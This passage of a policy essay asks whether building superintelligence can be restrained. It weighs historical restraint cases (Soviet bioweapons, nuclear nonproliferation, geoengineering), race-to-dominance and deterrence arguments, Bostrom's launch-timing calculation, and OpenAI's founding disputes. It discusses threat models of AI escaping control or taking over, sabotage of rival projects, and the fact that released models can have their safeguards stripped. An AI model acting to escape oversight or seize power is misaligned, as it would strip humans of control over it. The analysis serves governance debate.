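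The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its own weapons program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to expand to some time between 1969 and 1971. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading scientists won support for genetic engineering by offering the military new kinds of germs. Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its program. Four of them toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972, and the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet program that the Americans were still making biological weapons. The United States may have added to this distrust. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American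 disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied there was a secret American program.

The Soviet bioweapons program included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them disguised as civilian drug and vaccine research, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. According to *Nuclear blindness*, at least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Other governments learned its full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the program and publicly admitted in 1992 that it had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

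The Soviet biological weapons program is a serious problem for anyone who would rely on promises to keep countries from building superintelligence. The Soviet Union hid this very large program for nearly two decades, partly because it assumed that the United States was cheating. The American decision to give up biological weapons is also a weaker example of restraint than it first appears, because officials had decided that the weapons had little military use, and they kept their nuclear weapons. Still, the treaty made biological weapons illegitimate, and even the Soviet Union could work on them only in secret.

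### States that gave up nuclear weapons programs

By Maas's count, between 31 and 38 countries started or considered nuclear weapons programs, and most abandoned them. Nine countries have the weapons today. Lovely writes that many analysts in the 1960s and 1970s expected every country that could build a bomb to do so. He credits deliberate diplomacy, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with preventing that.

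Countries stopped pursuing nuclear weapons for different reasons. Sweden decided in the 1960s that a bomb would not make it safer. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to pressure from the United States, which also protected them. South Africa secretly built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990, as the apartheid government was ending. Controlling materials helped throughout, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large, specialized plants, and inspectors can measure what goes in and out of them.

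Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Even so, most countries have refrained from building nuclear weapons for more than half a century, despite the enormous military advantage these weapons offer.

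This success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons began after the first countries had built the bomb, and many governments gave up their own programs while relying on an ally's weapons. If the danger is that any superintelligence might escape control, limiting the number of builders to nine would not help. The closer comparison would be preventing anyone from building a nuclear weapon at all, which people failed to do.

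Preventing a first superintelligence might be easier than preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched AI Impacts' three cases, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulators can prevent an innovation more easily than its proliferation. Inventors need money, skilled colleagues and a stable country to work in, while imitators already know that the invention works and can often get the design.

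### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight away from the Earth, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could provide $1–10 trillion a year in benefits by reducing global warming, and would cost $1–10 billion. Scientists proposed the idea in 1974 and then mostly avoided it for three decades. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

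Outdoor experiments remained very hard to carry out. Harvard researchers planned a 2021 balloon test over northern Sweden that would release no particles, but called it off after environmental groups and the indigenous Saami people objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024. AI Impacts points out that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but showing that would require experiments.

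No general international ban on solar geoengineering was in force. Disapproval stopped university scientists, who depend on their reputations, but not everyone. In 2022 a small American company, Make Sunsets, began releasing balloons of sulfur dioxide and selling "cooling credits", and Mexico announced a ban on such experiments soon afterwards. The amounts were much too small to affect the climate. AI Impacts is not surprised that no government has yet tried to cool the climate this way, because the worst costs of warming still lie ahead. Restraint will be harder when a country is suffering badly from heat and can afford to act alone.

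### How AI compares

The table gives rough judgments of the features that made these technologies easier or harder to restrain.

| Technology | Profit for the builder | Who could do it | Visibility to outsiders | Scarce ingredient | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Little yet | A growing number of laboratories | Low | None | Easy for specialists |
| Germline editing | Small so far | Many laboratories | Low until a birth | None | Easy for specialists |
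| Biological weapons | None, and doubtful military value | Dozens of states | Low | Few | Fairly easy |
| Nuclear weapons | None, but great military value | Dozens of states | Fairly high | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Hard |
| Solar geoengineering | Little | Many states | High at full scale | None | Easy |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Very large | A handful of companies | High for buildings, low for what happens inside | Advanced chips | Hard to develop, easy to copy once trained |

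AI resembles nuclear weapons most in its physical requirements. The most capable models need huge computing sites, which use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide, and very few companies can make the chips. Lovely therefore thinks that governments could make cloud providers halt unsafe training runs, and could set a threshold that affects only developers who can spend more than $100 million on a single run. But governments would have to keep lowering that threshold as training costs fall.

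Inspectors could find a data center and still not know what it is for. Bomb-grade uranium has few other uses, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a search engine, and AI Impacts warns that these uses may be hard to tell apart. Inspectors would probably need access to records of what the chips were doing. Copying is also a bigger problem than it was for bombs, because someone who steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it, while stolen plans for a nuclear weapon still leave the thief to find the uranium.

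Maas identifies three features that helped people abandon technologies: a long period of development without profitable products, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He judged that AI lacked them or had them only weakly. That still looks right for the first two, since companies sell each new model and compete to build the next. AI Impacts adds that a taboo works best when a field is young, as it did in geoengineering, but many thousands of people already have careers in AI.

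### Whether AI is too profitable to restrain

Defenders of inevitability can reply that nobody has ever restrained a technology as profitable as AI. AI Impacts notes that Microsoft invested $10 billion in a single developer, OpenAI, in 2023. Human cloning and plague bombs, which were restrained, offered investors no similar opportunity.

In 2023, AI Impacts tried to answer this by adding up the value people gave up in its three cases. The totals run from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, while AI funding was then around $100 billion a year. But most of that value would have gone to the public. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, yet it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. AI Impacts concedes that this is the biggest reason to doubt its cases. The defenders of inevitability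 are therefore largely right about private profit.

Nuclear power shows that governments can give up a valuable industry that already exists. AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year by switching from coal to nuclear power, and that safety rules have made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Regulators get the blame if a reactor melts down but little credit for cheap electricity, so they lean towards caution. The effect of this caution grows over time, because companies that build few plants don't learn to build them cheaply. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. But France kept its reactors, and every country that gave them up could get electricity in other ways.

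Profits also depend partly on what the law allows. Lovely observes that governments, unlike companies, care about jobs and stability as well as money, and that they could stop the development of more powerful systems while letting people keep using the existing ones. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) gives the example of American school districts that banned smartphones after the devices had seemed unavoidable for years. The bans limited how children used phones but did not stop companies from developing them. A limit on superintelligence would be harder to accept, because investors fund today's AI partly in the hope that it will lead to more powerful systems.

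Grace answers that a superintelligence nobody could control would not be profitable. She points out that people around the world eat almost no sand, without any treaty, because hardly anyone benefits from eating it. If building a superintelligence meant near-certain death, developers would stop once they understood this. However, many of them think it is dangerous but probably survivable, and they can make a fortune before they find out whether they are right. Better evidence of the danger would weaken the incentive to build, but AI executives have already signed warnings, and their companies have kept building.

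Restraint may have been unwise in some of these cases. The long ban on strep A trials may have led to a great many deaths, and AI Impacts considers the American approach to nuclear safety badly mistaken. People can hold back a technology for poor reasons as well as good ones, so being able to restrain AI is not enough reason to do it.

### What the record can and cannot show

The cases show that people don't always build what is possible and tempting. Governments have given up programs that would have made them much more powerful, and scientists have put off experiments they badly wanted to do. Law, money, reputation and control of materials all helped restrain development in some places, usually in combination. Someone who says nobody can stop superintelligence therefore has to explain what makes it different.

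The most important difference between superintelligence and past technologies may be how much cheating the world could tolerate. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the amount that people built, while a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Suppose ten developers could build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back for a decade. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With three developers, it would be about 73%. With ten developers who each had a 99% chance, it would be about 90%.

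In reality, the developers' decisions would affect one another. Inspections could reassure all of them at once, while a rumor of cheating could start a race among them. Such a rumor helped drive the Soviet biological weapons program. No past technology combined such large private profits with the possibility that one violation would be irreversible, so we can't judge from history how likely restraint is to hold for AI. The nuclear record suggests that restraint would have the best chance if inspectors could check the large computing sites and governments controlled the supply of chips. Even then, some countries would probably cheat, and inspectors would have to catch them before they finished building superintelligence.

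## Why the technology is thought too powerful to leave to others

People who think superintelligence is too powerful to leave to others may believe that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else. They may also believe that each year without it means millions of preventable deaths, or that only powerful AI can protect people from other people's AI. Each belief needs its own evidence. If being first brings dominance, it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first, but preventing deaths is a reason to build it quickly no matter who does.

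### From faster research to military dominance

I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. People now call such a machine a superintelligence. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good expected the machine to start recursive self-improvement, which he called an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

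People often quote Good without the condition he attached. In the full sentence, which Bookmate reproduces from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1998 Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening line should be "extinction", because international competition would leave people unable to stop the machines from taking over.

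An intelligence explosion needs each improvement to lead to another that is at least as large. Suppose AI scores 100 on some scale of research ability and finds an improvement worth 10 points. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the total gain levels off at 20 points. If each is nine-tenths as large, it levels off at 100 points, which doubles the original ability. If the improvements don't shrink, the process continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips.

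The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on what AI has to improve. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, estimates that AI systems can build better software tools for themselves in days or weeks, but developing a new model takes a year or two and better hardware takes years. A very fast explosion would therefore have to come mostly from software.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that if AI improves fast enough, a project only slightly ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that when progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind, but if progress accelerates sharply, the first company to have AI improve itself could become many effective years ahead.

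Multiplying the time between two developers by how much AI speeds up research gives a simple estimate of that lead. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the gap between the leading developers at a few months. A three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress if AI made research ten times as fast, and 25 years if it made research a hundred times as fast. The leader would also have to keep its methods secret, because a rival who stole them could catch up almost at once.

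Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to countries in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the free world's survival is at stake in the race to AGI. His main example of what a technological lead can do is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology about 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones.

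Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. At that pace, more than ten times the usual rate, a two-year lead would equal at least 20 years of ordinary progress, while a three-month lead would probably equal only about three years. He thinks even three months could be enough, because AI might go from roughly matching humans to far exceeding them within a few months, and could then disable an army by hacking.

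It is much less clear how quickly a country could turn better research into military force. The coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them, and a missile design is useless until a factory builds the missile. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories and that hacking, small drones and biological weapons need less industry. Hacking is the most plausible fast route, but a government that had lost its computer networks might still have nuclear submarines.

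Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons too, by finding the submarines that carry them, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and shooting down the rest. All of this would have to work almost perfectly the first time. He cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles, but if those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would still have got through.

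He also thought that American labs were so insecure that China could easily steal their key methods, or even a finished model. If so, the United States had no lead it could rely on. He wanted the government to lock down the labs, but governments have not behaved as he expected. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the United States instead made commercial deals and loosened export controls. He finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts of computing and energy more convincing than his political ones.

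Aschenbrenner's best argument for a lead is that it would leave time for safety. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its AI was under control, which it could not do with a lead of two months. But the leader would have to be willing to use the time this way, and somebody who believes that a few months decide everything has a strong reason not to.

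### Whether anyone could win

Being first is not enough to win, because others would soon build the same thing. Aguirre argues that a winner must also stop everybody else, and he sees only four ways for a race to end:

- An agreement or some outside force stops it.
- One side builds AGI and prevents the others from doing so.
- The racers destroy each other's ability to continue.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

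He thinks a victory for one side would probably mean war, because any government that saw a rival close to a breakthrough would expect to lose its power and would try to seize or destroy the system.

Aschenbrenner replies that once it was clear the United States would win, it could offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not interfere in China's affairs, and in return China would accept safety rules and give up building superintelligence itself. He compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation system. But the United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The two countries negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty later, when each could already destroy the other. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would have to trust a country about to gain overwhelming power to keep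 its promises afterwards.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect rivals to act before that point. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out how this could escalate. A country might start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's model, then destroy data centers or the factories that supply their chips. The threat alone might make countries hold back.

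A builder's good intentions would do little to prevent an attack. Other governments could not verify those intentions, and even if they trusted the builder, they might attack because they feared the system would escape control. So someone can accept that superintelligence would bring enormous power and still think it foolish to try to build it first.

The deterrence plan depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time, being able to do lasting damage, and being willing to risk war. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks, while bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Rivals may also see no obvious moment to attack if AI improves gradually, or have no time to attack if it improves suddenly. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into separate claims so that each can be examined. *AI Deterrence Is Our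 Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) maintains that no superpower would let a rival gain an insurmountable lead, and that the right measures could make the standoff more stable.

Aschenbrenner agrees with them about the danger, since he expects countries to have "tremendous" incentives to strike first. Even unreliable sabotage can make a bid for dominance extremely risky. A government that wrongly believed a rival was close could start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

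Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic objection. They think nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like current methods, so no country could win the race to build one. Aguirre calls this a "suicide race" and thinks people can come to recognize one. He says the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals after realizing that nuclear winter would ruin the attacker even if the other side never fired back.

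The best reply is that nobody knows that control is impossible. A country might gain a decisive lead with AI that it could still control, and use that AI to work out how to control the next one. But people would have to be able to restrain a system strong enough to overwhelm a nuclear power, and its owners would have to know when it was about to become too strong. Leaders who accept a 10% or 25% chance of catastrophe may still take that risk if they think a rival otherwise will. Ord is more hopeful that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because people would see from existing systems how dangerous the next ones might be. That requires progress to be gradual enough for people to see the danger before superintelligence is built.

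### The cost of waiting

As the mathematician Olle Häggström recounts in *Full speed ahead!*, Amodei imagined in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. Amodei hoped this would bring cures for most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. About 60 million people die each year, so if he is right and the cures reach everybody quickly, each year of delay would mean up to that many preventable deaths.

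This is a good reason for somebody to build superintelligence soon, but not for any particular company or country to be the one that builds it. A cancer drug from a Chinese laboratory would help Americans as much as one from an American laboratory, unless its owners withheld it.

Bostrom has worked out what risk people might accept in exchange for much longer lives. He compares developing superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, medicine could keep everybody's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching now rather than never raises life expectancy if

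(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97.1%.

The highest acceptable risk depends mostly on the number 1,400. If people lived to 150, as Amodei hopes, a 30-year-old would have 120 years left and the highest acceptable risk would be 67%. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

The calculation also assumes that people must launch now or never. Bostrom then supposes that they can wait while researchers make AI safer, lowering the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The table shows how long they should wait to maximize the life expectancy of people now alive.

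| Risk of killing everyone if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. The wait is longest when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. One result is that people should launch superintelligence immediately even with a 50% chance of it killing everyone, if that chance falls by 1% a year.

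Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, *p* is 0.2, *r* is 0.105, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. That gives 0.67 years, or eight months. With these rates, people should stop waiting when the risk reaches 18.6%, however high it was to begin with. Another year would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would miss a successful launch because they died waiting.

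But Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is about 0.8%, less than a third of that, because most people are far from old age. With the actual rate in the same formula, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to about eleven years, or a little less because the people waiting would get older.

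Counting future generations makes an even bigger difference. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of this paper, although much of his earlier work is about their importance. If the aim is to protect humanity's whole future, the main danger in waiting is the chance that something other than AI destroys civilization first. The last row of this table uses an illustrative figure of 0.1% a year for that chance. In every row, safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year.

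| Yearly cost of waiting | AI risk at which people should launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die (Bostrom's assumption) | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 0.8% of people die (roughly the current rate) | 6% | 11 years |
| 0.1% chance that civilization ends | 1% | 29 years |

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more risk. A developer who mainly hopes to live for centuries may therefore want to launch much sooner than one who cares about everyone who might ever live.

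Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that most people don't think only about their own years of life. They said that people also want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end, and that some outcomes would be worse than death. One asked why Bostrom had not given more weight to progress in ordinary longevity medicine. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of morality at a time and did not endorse this part as the whole. He agreed that better longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile.

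Häggström is troubled that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes such a gamble. A defender of haste could answer that the old and the sick never agreed to wait, but a decision to delay, unlike extinction, can be reversed later.

Aguirre questions whether people need superintelligence to get these benefits. He favors "Tool AI", which could be extremely capable without combining great intelligence, broad abilities and the freedom to act on its own. Scientists could use it to look for cures while staying in charge. Defeating aging this way might well take longer, but by the figures above, a fairly long wait for a safer route could be acceptable.

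Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly to AGI and then pause, typically for a few months or years, before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn the most about safety during that pause because they could test the real system. He warns that a badly designed pause could last forever or drive the work into secret programs. Under his plan, a developer would pause just when Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could decide who rules the world. Someone who believes both of them has reason to rush to AGI and then skip the pause.

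### AI as protection against AI

Some people want powerful AI for protection rather than dominance. Hendrycks warns in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that criminals and terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. Human defenders might be too slow to respond. Bostrom says one possible downside of a pause is that people would lack more advanced AI that could help with dangers existing AI has already created.

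The argument is most convincing for computer security. If defenders get the best model six months before attackers get an equally good one, they can use that time to find and fix flaws. Biological attacks are harder to defend against because a virus can spread around the world in weeks, while a vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and distribute, even if AI designs it in an afternoon. Aschenbrenner worries that North Korea's biological weapons program, which now depends on a small circle of scientists, could one day use millions of AI scientists.

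Defenders need access to good AI, but most of them don't need to build it. A hospital can buy protection, and a government can require companies to give security teams a new model before selling it to anyone else. Stopping a criminal who is using last year's model doesn't take a superintelligence either. Defenders would need one only if somebody else had one, so the argument for building superintelligence as protection still depends on the claim that someone will build it anyway. If nobody can control such a system, a second one would only add to the danger.

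Aguirre concedes that good AI might help contain bad AI, but thinks people would have to give it enormous authority. A commander whose enemy makes decisions at machine speed cannot stop to approve every move, and would gradually leave more decisions to the AI. People could limit this, for instance by letting AI repair software but not control weapons, though such limits would be much harder to keep in a war they were losing.

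Protection for one country can look like a threat to another. A perfect missile shield would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. Aschenbrenner lists missile defense among the benefits of superintelligence, but he also gives it as a reason rivals might attack a country's computing sites before the shield is ready.

### The "ring of power"

In April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home, Altman published a blog post about the struggle over AI. According to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* (2026), he compared it to the ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over others and corrupts anyone who keeps it. The ring stood for "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself, and he said this philosophy makes people do crazy things.

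Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and later became a rival, had already used the comparison against him, claiming that the ring had corrupted him. *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI Cutting Corners on Safety* recounts how an interviewer raised this with Altman on stage, and adds that the charge could plausibly apply to Musk too. It could apply to anyone who believes that superintelligence is safe only in their own hands, including people who sincerely want to prevent a dictatorship.

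Altman proposes sharing the technology and working within the democratic process, even if that is slow and messy. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* calls the appeal to democracy a good instinct. But it says it is strange to ask the public to calm down when AI is advancing so quickly and Altman himself once described it as possibly the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

Sharing a superintelligence could mean selling access to it or giving away the model itself. If OpenAI sold everybody access, the company would still decide what the system could do and who could use it. If it gave away the model, neither OpenAI nor anyone else could ever regain that control. Aguirre notes that people who have a complete copy of a model can remove its safeguards, so releasing the model would also arm the criminals and terrorists whom defenders worry about.

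Democratic control would mean that elected governments could overrule OpenAI, and even order it to stop. To do this, they would need the power to inspect its systems and enforce their decisions before it built a superintelligence. If Aschenbrenner is right about how much power a superintelligence would bring, governments might not be able to make the company obey afterwards.

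## How the belief led to the founding of rival AI companies

Most of the leading AI companies began with people who distrusted whoever was ahead at the time. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they didn't want Google to build AGI first. Several of their colleagues later left to found Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and Musk founded xAI.

| Company | Founded | Whom the founders distrusted | What they promised to do differently |
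|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | No particular rival | Take safety seriously, later with an ethics board at Google |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google and DeepMind | Work as a nonprofit and spread the benefits widely |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI's leaders | Build carefully and push rivals to do the same |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google | Build an AI that seeks the truth |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Companies under commercial pressure | Sell nothing before a safe superintelligence |

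The evidence about OpenAI is unusually good because Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of the founders' private emails public. The emails show what they told each other at the time. Testimony from the 2026 trial is weaker evidence, since the witnesses were recalling conversations from about ten years earlier and had a lot to gain or lose. The public emails are still only a selection, and OpenAI (2024) published some of them to rebut Musk's claims. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines those with emails from the court case.

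### DeepMind and the quarrel with Larry Page

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London when most researchers avoided talking about AGI. They weren't trying to beat anyone in particular, but they knew the technology might be dangerous. Legg said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, as Tom's Hardware notes. The founders gained money and computers, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology but never disclosed who sat on it. DeepMind's leaders later spent years asking for more independence, which Google refused in 2021. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

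Musk had invested in DeepMind and was alarmed that Google now owned it. At the trial, he said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk said OpenAI existed because of that remark.

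This is Musk's own account of a private conversation, and he gave it in a case he hoped to win. His emails from the time are better evidence that he feared Google, although they focus on DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

### OpenAI as the alternative to Google

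On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk the idea for OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

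Altman made the strong version of the inevitability claim, that even humanity as a whole couldn't stop AI. He gave no argument for this in the email, and the only reason he gave for why the new laboratory would be safer than Google was who would own the results.

A month later Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that five people should govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk agreed to everything. This arrangement was the founders' first alternative to control by Google, though they later dropped it.

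Musk sent Altman a draft of OpenAI's public announcement in December 2015. It described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" that would spread AI as widely as possible. Less than three weeks earlier, he had told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. Both sides in the later lawsuit could therefore find support in what Musk wrote before OpenAI opened.

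OpenAI was competing from its first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff, and he asked Musk if he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI said in March 2024 that Musk had given the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors had given over $90 million.

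OpenAI's founders qualified their promise of openness within a month. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing helped with recruitment for now. Musk replied "Yup". They weren't hiding this completely, since in March Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine saying that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology.

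### Who would control AGI

By 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more money than donors would give, and they discussed turning OpenAI into a business. Musk wanted to run it. On September 13 he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He described a board that might grow to sixteen people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

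A week later Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, so they thought it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

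The email shows the problem with relying on good intentions. Brockman and Sutskever thought Musk might decide to become a dictator once the company was close to AGI, and that by then nobody could remove him. They didn't accuse him of already planning this. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising the problem sooner.

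Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with the nonprofit. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board the next month. That December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis".

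In January 2018 Brockman proposed a different way to keep up with Google. He called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool, and said that to keep it OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' profits. By March 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion and had just put in another $122 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

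OpenAI still promises to spread power widely. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that a handful of companies could control superintelligence, and that it would be much better for power to be decentralized among people. He wants democratic processes, and not only AI laboratories, to settle the key decisions. The founders made a similar promise in 2015, but OpenAI is now one of the few companies that could control superintelligence.

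### What the 2026 trial added

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, and he accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He wanted the court to award huge damages, remove Altman from the board and undo the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

Musk testified that nobody who hoped to profit from AI should control it, because otherwise it could end up "killing us all". He later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied through hours of questions that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge.

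Altman testified that Musk had at first asked for 90% of the equity, DW reported. He also recalled that the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk said it might pass to his children. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman said that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect.

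The documents from 2017 support part of this. That September, an adviser in touch with both sides wrote that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50–60% of the equity, and Musk wrote that his initial control would change quickly. The stories about the 90% and the children depend on the memory of Altman, who was a defendant.

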